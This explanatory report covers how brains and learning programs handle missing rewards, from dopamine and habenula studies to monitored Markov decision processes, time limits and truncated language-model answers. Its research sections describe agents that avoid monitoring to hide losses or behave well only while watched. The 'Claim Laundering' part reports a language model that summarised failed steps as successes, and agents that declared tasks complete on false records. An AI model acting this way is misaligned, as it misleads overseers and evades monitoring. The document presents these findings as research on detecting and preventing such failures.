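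Animals can also learn from an omission without the pause. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* gives the example of weekends, when people stay home because they know what day it is, without having to relearn the value of going to work. In the experiment, mice performed a task with hidden states, and whether they got a reward strongly affected their next choice. Activating or inhibiting their dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome did not change this effect. The mice apparently used each outcome to work out which state they were in, while dopamine helped them learn the values of the states more slowly. Dopamine can therefore matter a great deal in one task and very little in another, depending on whether the animal has to relearn a value or only recognize a familiar situation.

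### Where the dip comes from

Much of the signal behind the pause comes from the lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain. *The role of the habenula in drug addiction* credits this discovery to a 2007 experiment with monkeys by Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka. A review by Sosa, Mata-Luévanos and Buenrostro-Jáuregui (2021), *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission*, reports that the structure is activated by unexpected omissions, cues that predict an omission, unpleasant events, and cues that predict those events. Its activity alone therefore does not distinguish a missing reward from an unpleasant event.

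*Habenula Lesions Reveal that Multiple Mechanisms Underlie Dopamine Prediction Errors* (Tian and Uchida, 2015) found that after the habenula was destroyed in mice, dopamine neurons paused less when a reward was omitted, and their responses to better-than-expected rewards no longer reliably reflected the size of the error. But the neurons still responded to such rewards, so part of the prediction error must reach them by a route other than the habenula.

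An animal can notice that a reward is missing only if it remembers what it was expecting, so damage to memory should affect the pause in dopamine firing that follows an omission. The conclusion of *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a study of rats, fits this idea, because the hippocampus is essential for many kinds of memory. The pause is also hard to detect in single cells. Of 44 neurons in the study's healthy rats, 13 changed their firing significantly after unexpected rewards, but only seven did after omissions.

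### Dopamine neurons that fire more at an omission

If a missing reward only ever lowered expectations, animals would give up too easily on rewards that depend on chance. Ishino, Kamada and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward*, found dopamine neurons in rats that may help prevent this.

The rats started each trial by pushing a lever away. They then smelled one of three odours, which signalled a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of sweet water. They pulled the lever back to find out whether they would get it. The rats had no options to choose between, so they could get more water only by finishing the trial and starting another.

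Of the 36 neurons that the researchers identified with certainty as dopamine neurons, 16 behaved as prediction-error theory predicts. Another 15 did the opposite, firing more when a water reward with a 50% chance did not come and less when it did. They also fired more at a surprising omission than at an expected one, so they were not just responding to the lack of water. These responses came slightly later than those of the ordinary dopamine neurons.

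The more some of these neurons fired after a surprising omission, the sooner the rat pushed the lever for the next trial. The relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.34 in the paper's example neuron), but across all the neurons the correlations tended to be negative more than chance would explain (p = 0.025). The analysis excluded the roughly one-fifth of these trials in which the rats were slow or stopped working.

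The rats took longer to move on after a surprising omission of water than after an expected one. The researchers suggest that the rats were checking whether the water might still come.

Ishino and colleagues then stopped giving rewards for several days after the even-odds cue, which was now a sound. They measured dopamine in the upper front part of the nucleus accumbens, which receives input from the area where they had found the unusual neurons. On the first day, higher dopamine about a second after the omission was associated with a faster start to the next trial. By the last day, the rats moved on to the next trial sooner, and the association with dopamine appeared earlier. In a different task, where the rats could only wait for the next reward, the dopamine signal was present at first and then faded.

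The researchers interpret the signal as an error that helps animals cope actively with a missing reward. The fading supports this interpretation, since a rat that can only wait has nothing to adjust. But the signal does not indicate why the reward was missing. It appeared both when the reward was omitted by chance and when the experimenters had stopped it, and in both cases the right response was to move on to the next trial.

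### Which reward is missing

The subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement, also responds to omitted rewards. Breysse, Pelloux and Baunez (2015), in *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats*, trained rats to hold down a lever while one of two lights signaled a weak or a strong sugar solution. On 20% of successful trials, the rat went to the cup and found nothing.

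Of the 366 neurons that responded when the rat reached the cup, 198 responded differently depending on whether the sugar was there, and 34 responded only when it was missing. Response strength did not depend on which solution was missing (p = 0.9). A prediction error should be larger when the strong solution is missing, because the rats clearly preferred it, so Breysse and colleagues conclude that these neurons signal omissions but not proper prediction errors.

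Information about which solution was missing may still be present. Of the 34 neurons that responded only to omissions, 33 were specific to one of the two solutions, with about half responding to each. Another brain area could therefore identify the missing solution from which neurons responded, though not from how strongly they responded. About as many neurons fired less as fired more, so averaging across them could also hide differences. In this report's terms, these neurons separate the event "no reward" from the value of the reward better than dopamine neurons do, and they may also track which reward was missing.

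### When the missing event is a shock

People feel relief when something bad doesn't happen. In prediction-error terms, a shock of strength m with probability p has an expected value of −mp, so its omission produces an error of 0 − (−mp) = +mp. Relief should therefore grow with both the strength and the probability of the shock.

Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet (2025), in *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling*, tested this with 31 people in a brain scanner. Before each trial, a screen showed the probability of an electric shock (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and, unless the probability was 0%, its strength (weak, moderate or strong). When no shock came, people rated how pleasant their relief was.

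Relief was greater for stronger and more probable shocks, but strength had a much larger effect (effect size 0.55, compared with 0.05 for probability). Under the formula, raising the probability from 25% to 75% should triple the error. People may have stopped believing the stated probabilities, because the shock actually came on 25% of trials at all three intermediate probabilities.

Activity in the midbrain region that contains most dopamine neurons showed a similar pattern. It was higher when stronger shocks were omitted, but the effect of probability was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The effect of probability was larger among the 21 people whose skin responses showed that they expected a shock more at 75% than at 25%.

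The researchers then applied a stricter standard. The economist Andrew Caplin and colleagues had set out three conditions, or axioms, that any signal must meet to count as a reward prediction error:

- It is larger for better outcomes.
- It is smaller for outcomes that were more likely.
- It is the same for all fully predicted outcomes, because none of them involves an error.

The midbrain failed the last test. It responded more strongly to a fully expected shock than to the fully expected absence of one. Under the axioms, its activity is therefore not a pure prediction error.

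Willems and colleagues argue that the test was unfair because the midbrain also responds to any intense event, and a shock is intense even when people expect it. The scanner cannot separate that response from a prediction error, or show whether the activity came from dopamine neurons. They suggest comparing a fully expected omission with an uneventful moment between trials. This would avoid the problem, but almost any brain signal should respond similarly to two moments when nothing happens, so passing the new test would be much weaker evidence than passing the old one.

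## Zero reward and unobserved reward in machine learning

Most learning programs have no way to represent an animal's uncertainty about whether a missing reward was bad luck, a delay or a reward it failed to see. Their update rule needs a number at every step, so the programmer has to decide in advance what "no reward" means. Programmers usually choose zero. The alternative is *null*, a marker for a missing reading, which the program then has to handle separately.

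### Adding up rewards or predicting the next one

In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised in 2024), Steven Byrnes contrasts two kinds of value function. The standard kind estimates the sum of all future rewards, while the other estimates only the next reward, whenever it comes. Byrnes describes a step on which nothing happens as having a reward of zero for the first kind and null for the second.

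Without discounting, each learner moves V(s) towards a different target:

sum of rewards: r + V(s′)

next reward: r if a reward arrives, and V(s′) if none does

When no reward is observed, both targets equal V(s′), so the two learners make the same update. When a reward is observed, the first learner's target is the reward plus V(s′), and the second's is the reward alone. An observed reward of zero therefore sets the second learner's target to zero but leaves the first's at V(s′), the same as if no reward had been observed.

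Both kinds of value function would learn the same numbers if the only reward came at the end, as it did for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss when the game was over, and nothing before that.

The two versions give different results for a stubbed toe. If it hurts for 20 seconds on one occasion and 40 on another, and each second counts as −1, the rewards sum to −20 and −40, but the next reward is −1 both times. Byrnes doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and suggests that the brain works more like the next-reward version. This is weak evidence, because people may remember pain by different rules from those they use to predict it. Byrnes also points out that either version can reproduce the results of the other if the reward can depend on the current value estimate.

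The choice between zero and null also determines what a learner estimates for a gamble that yields a reward of 1 in half of trials. If it records each losing trial as zero, its estimate settles at 0.5, the expected value. If it records null and skips the update, the estimate settles at 1, the reward size. It then has no record of the probability, and losses never lower the estimate. Learning from a loss therefore requires some mechanism to determine that the reward isn't coming. In Byrnes's model of digestion, an inborn circuit does this. A learned predictor triggers the release of digestive enzymes when it predicts food. If no food has come after a long wait, the circuit overrides the predictor and stops the enzymes, and the predictor learns from the correction.

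### Rewards that the agent cannot see

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor. It assumes that the agent sees every reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption by adding a second process, the *monitor*, which controls what the agent sees.

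The environment has its own states and actions, and produces a reward rᴱ at each step. The monitor also has states sᴹ and actions aᴹ, and produces a reward rᴹ, which is often a charge for being watched. A monitor function then determines what the agent sees of the environment's reward:

observed reward = M(rᴱ, sᴹ, aᴹ), which is either a number or ⊥

The symbol ⊥ stands for null. The agent's task is to maximize

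E[Σ γᵗ(rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)]

where the sum runs over all steps t. This formula contains the true reward rᴱ, and the monitor function does not appear in it. A household robot that spills water while its owner is out has done just as badly as one that spills it in front of the owner.

The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment. For example, if a camera covers only the kitchen, the robot can get feedback by going there. But the environment's rewards never depend on the monitor, so an agent can still use what it learned under supervision once nobody is watching.

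Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. Suppose the supervisor gives a robot a reward of 1 for each clean plate, and washing a plate uses energy valued at 0.3. The robot's estimate of the reward for a plate has reached 1, and its learning rate is 0.2. After the supervisor leaves, every reward reading is null. If the program records null as zero, the estimate falls to 0.8 after one plate, 0.33 after five and 0.26 after six. The estimate is then below the value of the energy used, so the robot stops washing plates, even though clean plates are as valuable as before.

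If the robot can tell whether the supervisor is in the room, it learns a value of 1 with the supervisor present and 0 otherwise, so it works only when the supervisor is there.

Treating an unobserved reward as zero can also mislead an agent that chooses when to see its rewards. Parisi and colleagues describe three places, A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 2, and moving back gives −10. Of the two moves between B and C, one gives 1 and the other gives −1. The agent sees a reward only if it asks to, and otherwise sees null. Asking carries no penalty, but if null counts as zero, the agent can make a loss look like zero by not asking.

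| Route | True total per round trip | Apparent total if null counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −8 | 2 |
| Between B and C | 0 | 1 |

The agent chooses the route between A and B, which is the worse of the two.

### Five ways to handle a null

Parisi and colleagues tested several remedies on a grid of nine cells. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.2 for each step on which it was monitored. The second and third versions of the grid added cells with a penalty of 10. In the third, the agent could turn the monitor on or off only by walking to a button. Each method reached the same result in all 100 runs.

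| What the program does with null | Plain grid | Penalties | Penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skips the update | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns separate values for the two kinds of reward and maximizes their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Learns separate values and puts the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fills in the average reward seen before | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

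When the agent treated an unobserved reward (null) as zero, it crossed penalty cells without monitoring and asked for monitoring only where it expected a positive reward. When it skipped the update instead, it learned nothing about moves it made without monitoring. It asked for monitoring at every step, even though this reduced its reward, and it moved at random when the monitor was off in the third version.

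Learning two separate values failed in the third version because the two can be highest for different moves. In one corner, the environment value was highest for taking the safe path to the goal, while the monitor value was highest for crossing the penalty cells to end the episode and stop the monitor's penalties. The sum of the two was highest for walking into the wall. When the agent put the environment value first, it never made the detour to switch the monitor off.

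The method that succeeded keeps a table of the average reward for each action in each state, and updates it only when the agent sees a reward. (Parisi and colleagues call this a reward model, although it isn't trained on human comparisons.) When the reading is null, the agent uses the average from the table. They prove that this method eventually finds the best policy if the agent can get from any state to any other, every reward is visible at least some of the time, and the monitor always shows either the true reward or null. The method learns more slowly than an agent that sees every reward, which learned up to twice as fast when rewards were noisy.

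### Looking for hidden rewards

Filling in the average works only if the agent has seen the reward often enough, so it needs a good way to explore. A popular method is *optimism*, in which the agent assumes that anything untried will bring a high reward, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is smaller than expected.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how optimistic exploration fails when rewards are hidden. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. It can observe a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which gives a negative reward. An optimistic agent takes the near coin and gets a null reading. This leaves its high estimate of the coin's value unchanged, so it keeps taking the near coin. It never pushes the button, because the negative reward for doing so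 is the only reward it is certain of.

Their method separates exploration from estimated value. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It goes to the least-tried combination whenever

ln(t) / N > threshold

where t is the number of steps so far and N is the count for that combination. With a threshold of 1, the agent aims to have tried everything at least 7 times by step 1,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up less and less of its time. To find the way, it learns to predict its own future visits, as in Dayan's successor representation. An agent can always see where it has been, even when it can't see the reward.

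The researchers compared this method with five others, using five kinds of monitor and 100 runs for each combination. Only this method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs under every monitor. Optimism performed best when the environment was predictable and every reward was visible, but it settled on worse policies when each nonzero reward had a 50% chance of being hidden.

### Rewards that can never be seen

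Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. For these, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the lowest possible reward. More formally, the agent considers every task it could not distinguish from its own and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

Suppose one path leads to gold worth 0.1. Another leads either to a treasure worth 1 or to a snake worth −10, and the agent will never see which. The cautious agent takes the gold. An agent that maximized expected value would do the same unless it thought the treasure was at least 92% likely, because p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 reaches 0.1 at about p = 0.92. But the cautious agent ignores probability, so it would still take the gold if the snake were worth only −0.1, even though a 19% chance of treasure would then justify the risk.

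Caution can also prevent the agent from looking. If every unseen reward counts as terrible, the agent stays away from places where it could have seen one. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between cautious episodes and episodes in which the agent only tries to see new rewards. In the second kind, an action is more attractive if the agent still has a good chance of seeing its reward. After n failed attempts, the highest chance that the program still considers plausible is

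1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, this is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up.

This method beat the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and did about as well on the other five. In a separate test, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, even when it was active. The agent learned more slowly but still found the cautious policy. Giving the agent information in advance about how the monitor worked reduced the steps it needed by about 30%.

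Some of the improvement on tasks with permanently hidden rewards comes from the low default rather than better exploration. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the 2024 method also eventually reaches the cautious policy if its reward estimates start low. The tasks were also small enough for the program to count visits to every state, and the researchers tuned the settings by hand for each environment.

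### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

A neural network can estimate rewards it has never observed from those it has observed in similar situations. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) simulated a plant-watering robot in a room with too many possible states to list in a table. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. When it could give up some reward to be monitored, the earlier failures recurred. Treating missing (null) rewards as zero made the robot request monitoring constantly, and skipping the update when a reward was missing made it request monitoring whenever it watered. Using a network to predict the missing rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour.

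In another test, the robot could observe rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered plants properly in both halves, although its observations didn't rule out that watering on the right could be harmful. Watering on the right was the correct choice because plants were worth the same on both sides.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants. The network's average squared error on unseen rewards was more than two billion times its error on seen ones. The ratio is this large mainly because the network had learned the seen rewards almost perfectly. A network can therefore be extremely accurate on every reward that anyone can check and still be badly wrong about the rest.

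To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 networks from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten and trained the policy to raise its score from whichever network scored it lowest. This reduced watering of one unfamiliar kind of plant to about a fifth of its previous level, while the robot watered familiar plants somewhat more. As with ensembles of reward models, this method doesn't help if every network makes the same error.

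Monitored decision processes are still a research tool, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling list tests in real applications as future work. Several older default readings, however, are in everyday use and raise the same problem.

### When an episode stops

Researchers usually train agents in episodes and cut each one off after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that a program has to distinguish these cutoffs from episodes that end by themselves, for example because a robot falls over.

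Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it walks and γ is 0.99. If it can walk forever, its position is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the time limit arrives, the program has to set a target for the last step. If it treats the cut-off as a real ending, it assumes that all later rewards are zero, and the target is 1. If it treats the cut-off as an interruption, the later rewards are unseen, and it fills in its own estimate of them:

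r + γV(s′) = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

Under the first reading, the robot learns that a good position is nearly worthless. Under the second, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Counting the reward after a time limit as zero is correct when the limit is part of the task, but the agent then needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't do this, so its best option is never to jump.

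In a small grid world, an agent's behavior depends on how it treats the cut-off. Reaching one goal gives a reward of 50, reaching another gives 20, each move subtracts 1, and the episode stops after three steps. An agent that treats the cut-off as an ending and doesn't know how much time is left heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. If it does know, it stays put when both goals are out of reach. An agent that treats the cut-off as an interruption learns to go for the more valuable goal, however far away it is.

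Current software makes the distinction easy to draw. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, has separate signals for whether an episode has "terminated" or was "truncated", though the programmer still has to use them correctly.

### The zero after the end

As Pardo and colleagues note, researchers commonly treat a real ending as a move into a final state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. This makes ending worse for the agent than continuing if every other step gives a positive reward, and better if every other step gives a negative one.

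In 2018 Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues showed that this hidden zero biases a form of imitation learning in which an agent earns rewards for behaving like an expert. A classifier estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and a formula turns D into a reward. Two common formulas are −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, and ln D, which is always negative.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can either finish its task with one expert-like move (D = 0.9) or keep making clumsy moves forever (D = 0.1). Under the positive formula, finishing earns a single reward of 2.3, while the clumsy moves earn about 0.105 each, for a discounted total of 10.5, so the agent never finishes. The negative formula instead teaches a walking agent to fall over at once, because falling with one clumsy move earns −2.3, while walking like an expert forever earns a total of −10.5.

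In both cases the classifier classifies the moves correctly, and the error comes from giving the final state a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by learning a reward for the final state, as for any other state.

### When zero is a good guess

Counting a missing reward as zero can also work well. In 2022 Tianhe Yu and colleagues studied agents that learn from recordings of past behaviour alone, only some of which had reward labels. The researchers gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, which made the unlabelled recordings useful without estimating the missing rewards.

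Suppose a few labelled recordings show a robot standing at a drawer and opening it, for a reward of 1, and many unlabelled ones show it crossing the room to the drawer. The steps across the room earn no reward, so labelling them zero is correct, and the recordings show how to reach the drawer. With γ = 0.9, a position three steps away gets a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Without the unlabelled recordings, the robot would have no data about that position.

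Assigning zero reward to unlabelled recordings is less accurate if some of them contain successes. If one drawer opening in ten is correctly labelled with a reward of 1 and the other nine count as zero, the average reward for opening the drawer is 0.1. The robot may still learn to open it, because nothing else in the room is rewarded. If rewards are never negative, zero is also the cautious guess, since a wrong label can only make an action look worse than it is.

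The same default failed on Parisi and colleagues' grid because neither condition held. Some hidden rewards were far below zero, and the agent could choose which rewards to hide.

### Answers that run out of room

Developers who train language models to reason set a maximum length for each answer. If the model reaches the limit before it finishes, the training program cuts the answer off and by default penalizes it, even though nobody knows whether it would have been right. According to *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for this kind of training, the penalty adds noise because it can punish sound reasoning just for being long.

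*DAPO* describes two alternatives. One is *overlong filtering*, which treats the reward as null and leaves the unfinished answer out of the update. The other is a penalty that grows with length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

r − λ · max(0, (length − safe length) / (maximum length − safe length))

An answer of 18,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes) loses 0.5 if λ = 1, the safe length is 16,000 tokens and the maximum is 20,000.

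The model's behaviour affects which answers are cut off, because the model controls how long they are. If it did not, filtering would be the right choice. With filtering, a wrong answer that runs past the limit does not lower the chance of similar answers in future, as a wrong answer normally would. *VL Norm* (2025) tested filtering and the gradual penalty on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither improved results. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because wrong answers past the limit went uncorrected. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which limited how much the model explored.

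Results from one puzzle and one small model aren't enough to settle the question. The 2026 guide still presents both techniques as components of the *DAPO* method, and developers have no default here that is as well justified as the one for time limits.

### Did the last step work?

Language-model agents face a related problem after every action. A tap on a phone screen may miss its target without producing an error message. The agent then has to work out whether the step took effect, and its own record of what it did often conflicts with the current screen.

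*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies *decision models*, small, fast models that choose an agent's next move from a list of options. In one example, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi. According to the record, the agent had done so, but the switch on the screen was off. The decision model gave stopping a probability of 0.65.

The researchers built 6,175 test cases from phone use, simulated household tasks and online shopping. Within each set of cases, they changed one thing at a time: whether the screen showed that the step had worked, whether the record listed the attempt, and whether the record included a claim of success. The table shows the phone results. Its middle columns give the geometric mean of the factor by which each change multiplied a model's probability of declaring the task complete. Jev is a commercial model, and the other three are open.

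| Model | Screen shows success | Record lists the attempt | Record claims success | Declared completion after a failed step with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 1.05 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 95% |
| Kev-4B | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 96% |
| decider-12b | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 84% |
| Jev | 1.8 | 10 | 2.6 | 88% |

For Jev, listing the attempt raised the probability tenfold, while showing that it had worked did not double it. Some part of the record had a larger average effect than the observation for all four models in all three settings. After a failed step with a false claim of success, the models stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53–100% of cases.

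False records can occur without an attacker. In one experiment, a language model asked to summarize failed steps reported success in 39% of its summaries, even though it was shown the unchanged screen.

The decision models nevertheless contained better information than their choices reflected. The researchers trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether the step had worked, and tested them on cases where the record always claimed success. On phones, the probes ranked a successful step above a failed one 74–79% of the time, compared with 51–61% for the models' own output scores and 50% for chance. The probes were perfect in the other two settings, but this is less impressive because a simple classifier that read only the text was perfect too. On phones, that classifier scored 59% across all the test cases, compared with 77–80% for the probes.

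To find where the information was lost, the researchers copied hidden states between matched cases, one layer at a time. In a 32-layer model on phones, copying layer 24 transferred 60% of the screen's effect on the decision but only 25% of the claim's effect. Copying layer 30 transferred 62% of the claim's effect. The screen's effect therefore appeared in earlier layers than the claim's.

One experiment used a middle-layer probe as a veto in working agents, with silent failures added on purpose. If a model chose to stop, proceed or buy, but the probe suggested that the last step had failed, the agent took its next-best option.

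| Percentage of tasks completed | Phone simulator | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| Veto from the probe | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

The probe was the only method that helped in all three settings, but its advantage over random vetoes was not statistically significant in the household tasks. About 80% of the steps it checked in those tasks followed a real failure, so trying again was nearly always right. An extra question worked just as well in two settings, but it required another call to the model.

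The probe also needed training data from the agent it would supervise. When the researchers trained it on their constructed cases instead, it vetoed 95% of purchases and the shopping success rate fell to 2.5%. Training the decision model itself on phone examples reduced false completions on phones from 91% to 47%, but made no difference to its decisions in the other settings.

The veto depends on how likely the step is to have worked, but not on how bad a mistake would be. The researchers set its threshold to balance the rates of the two possible errors. Under the rule that Yamin and colleagues used, if buying the wrong product were nine times as bad as an unnecessary check, the agent should buy only when the probability of success is at least 90%. An agent that can easily cancel orders could accept a much lower probability.
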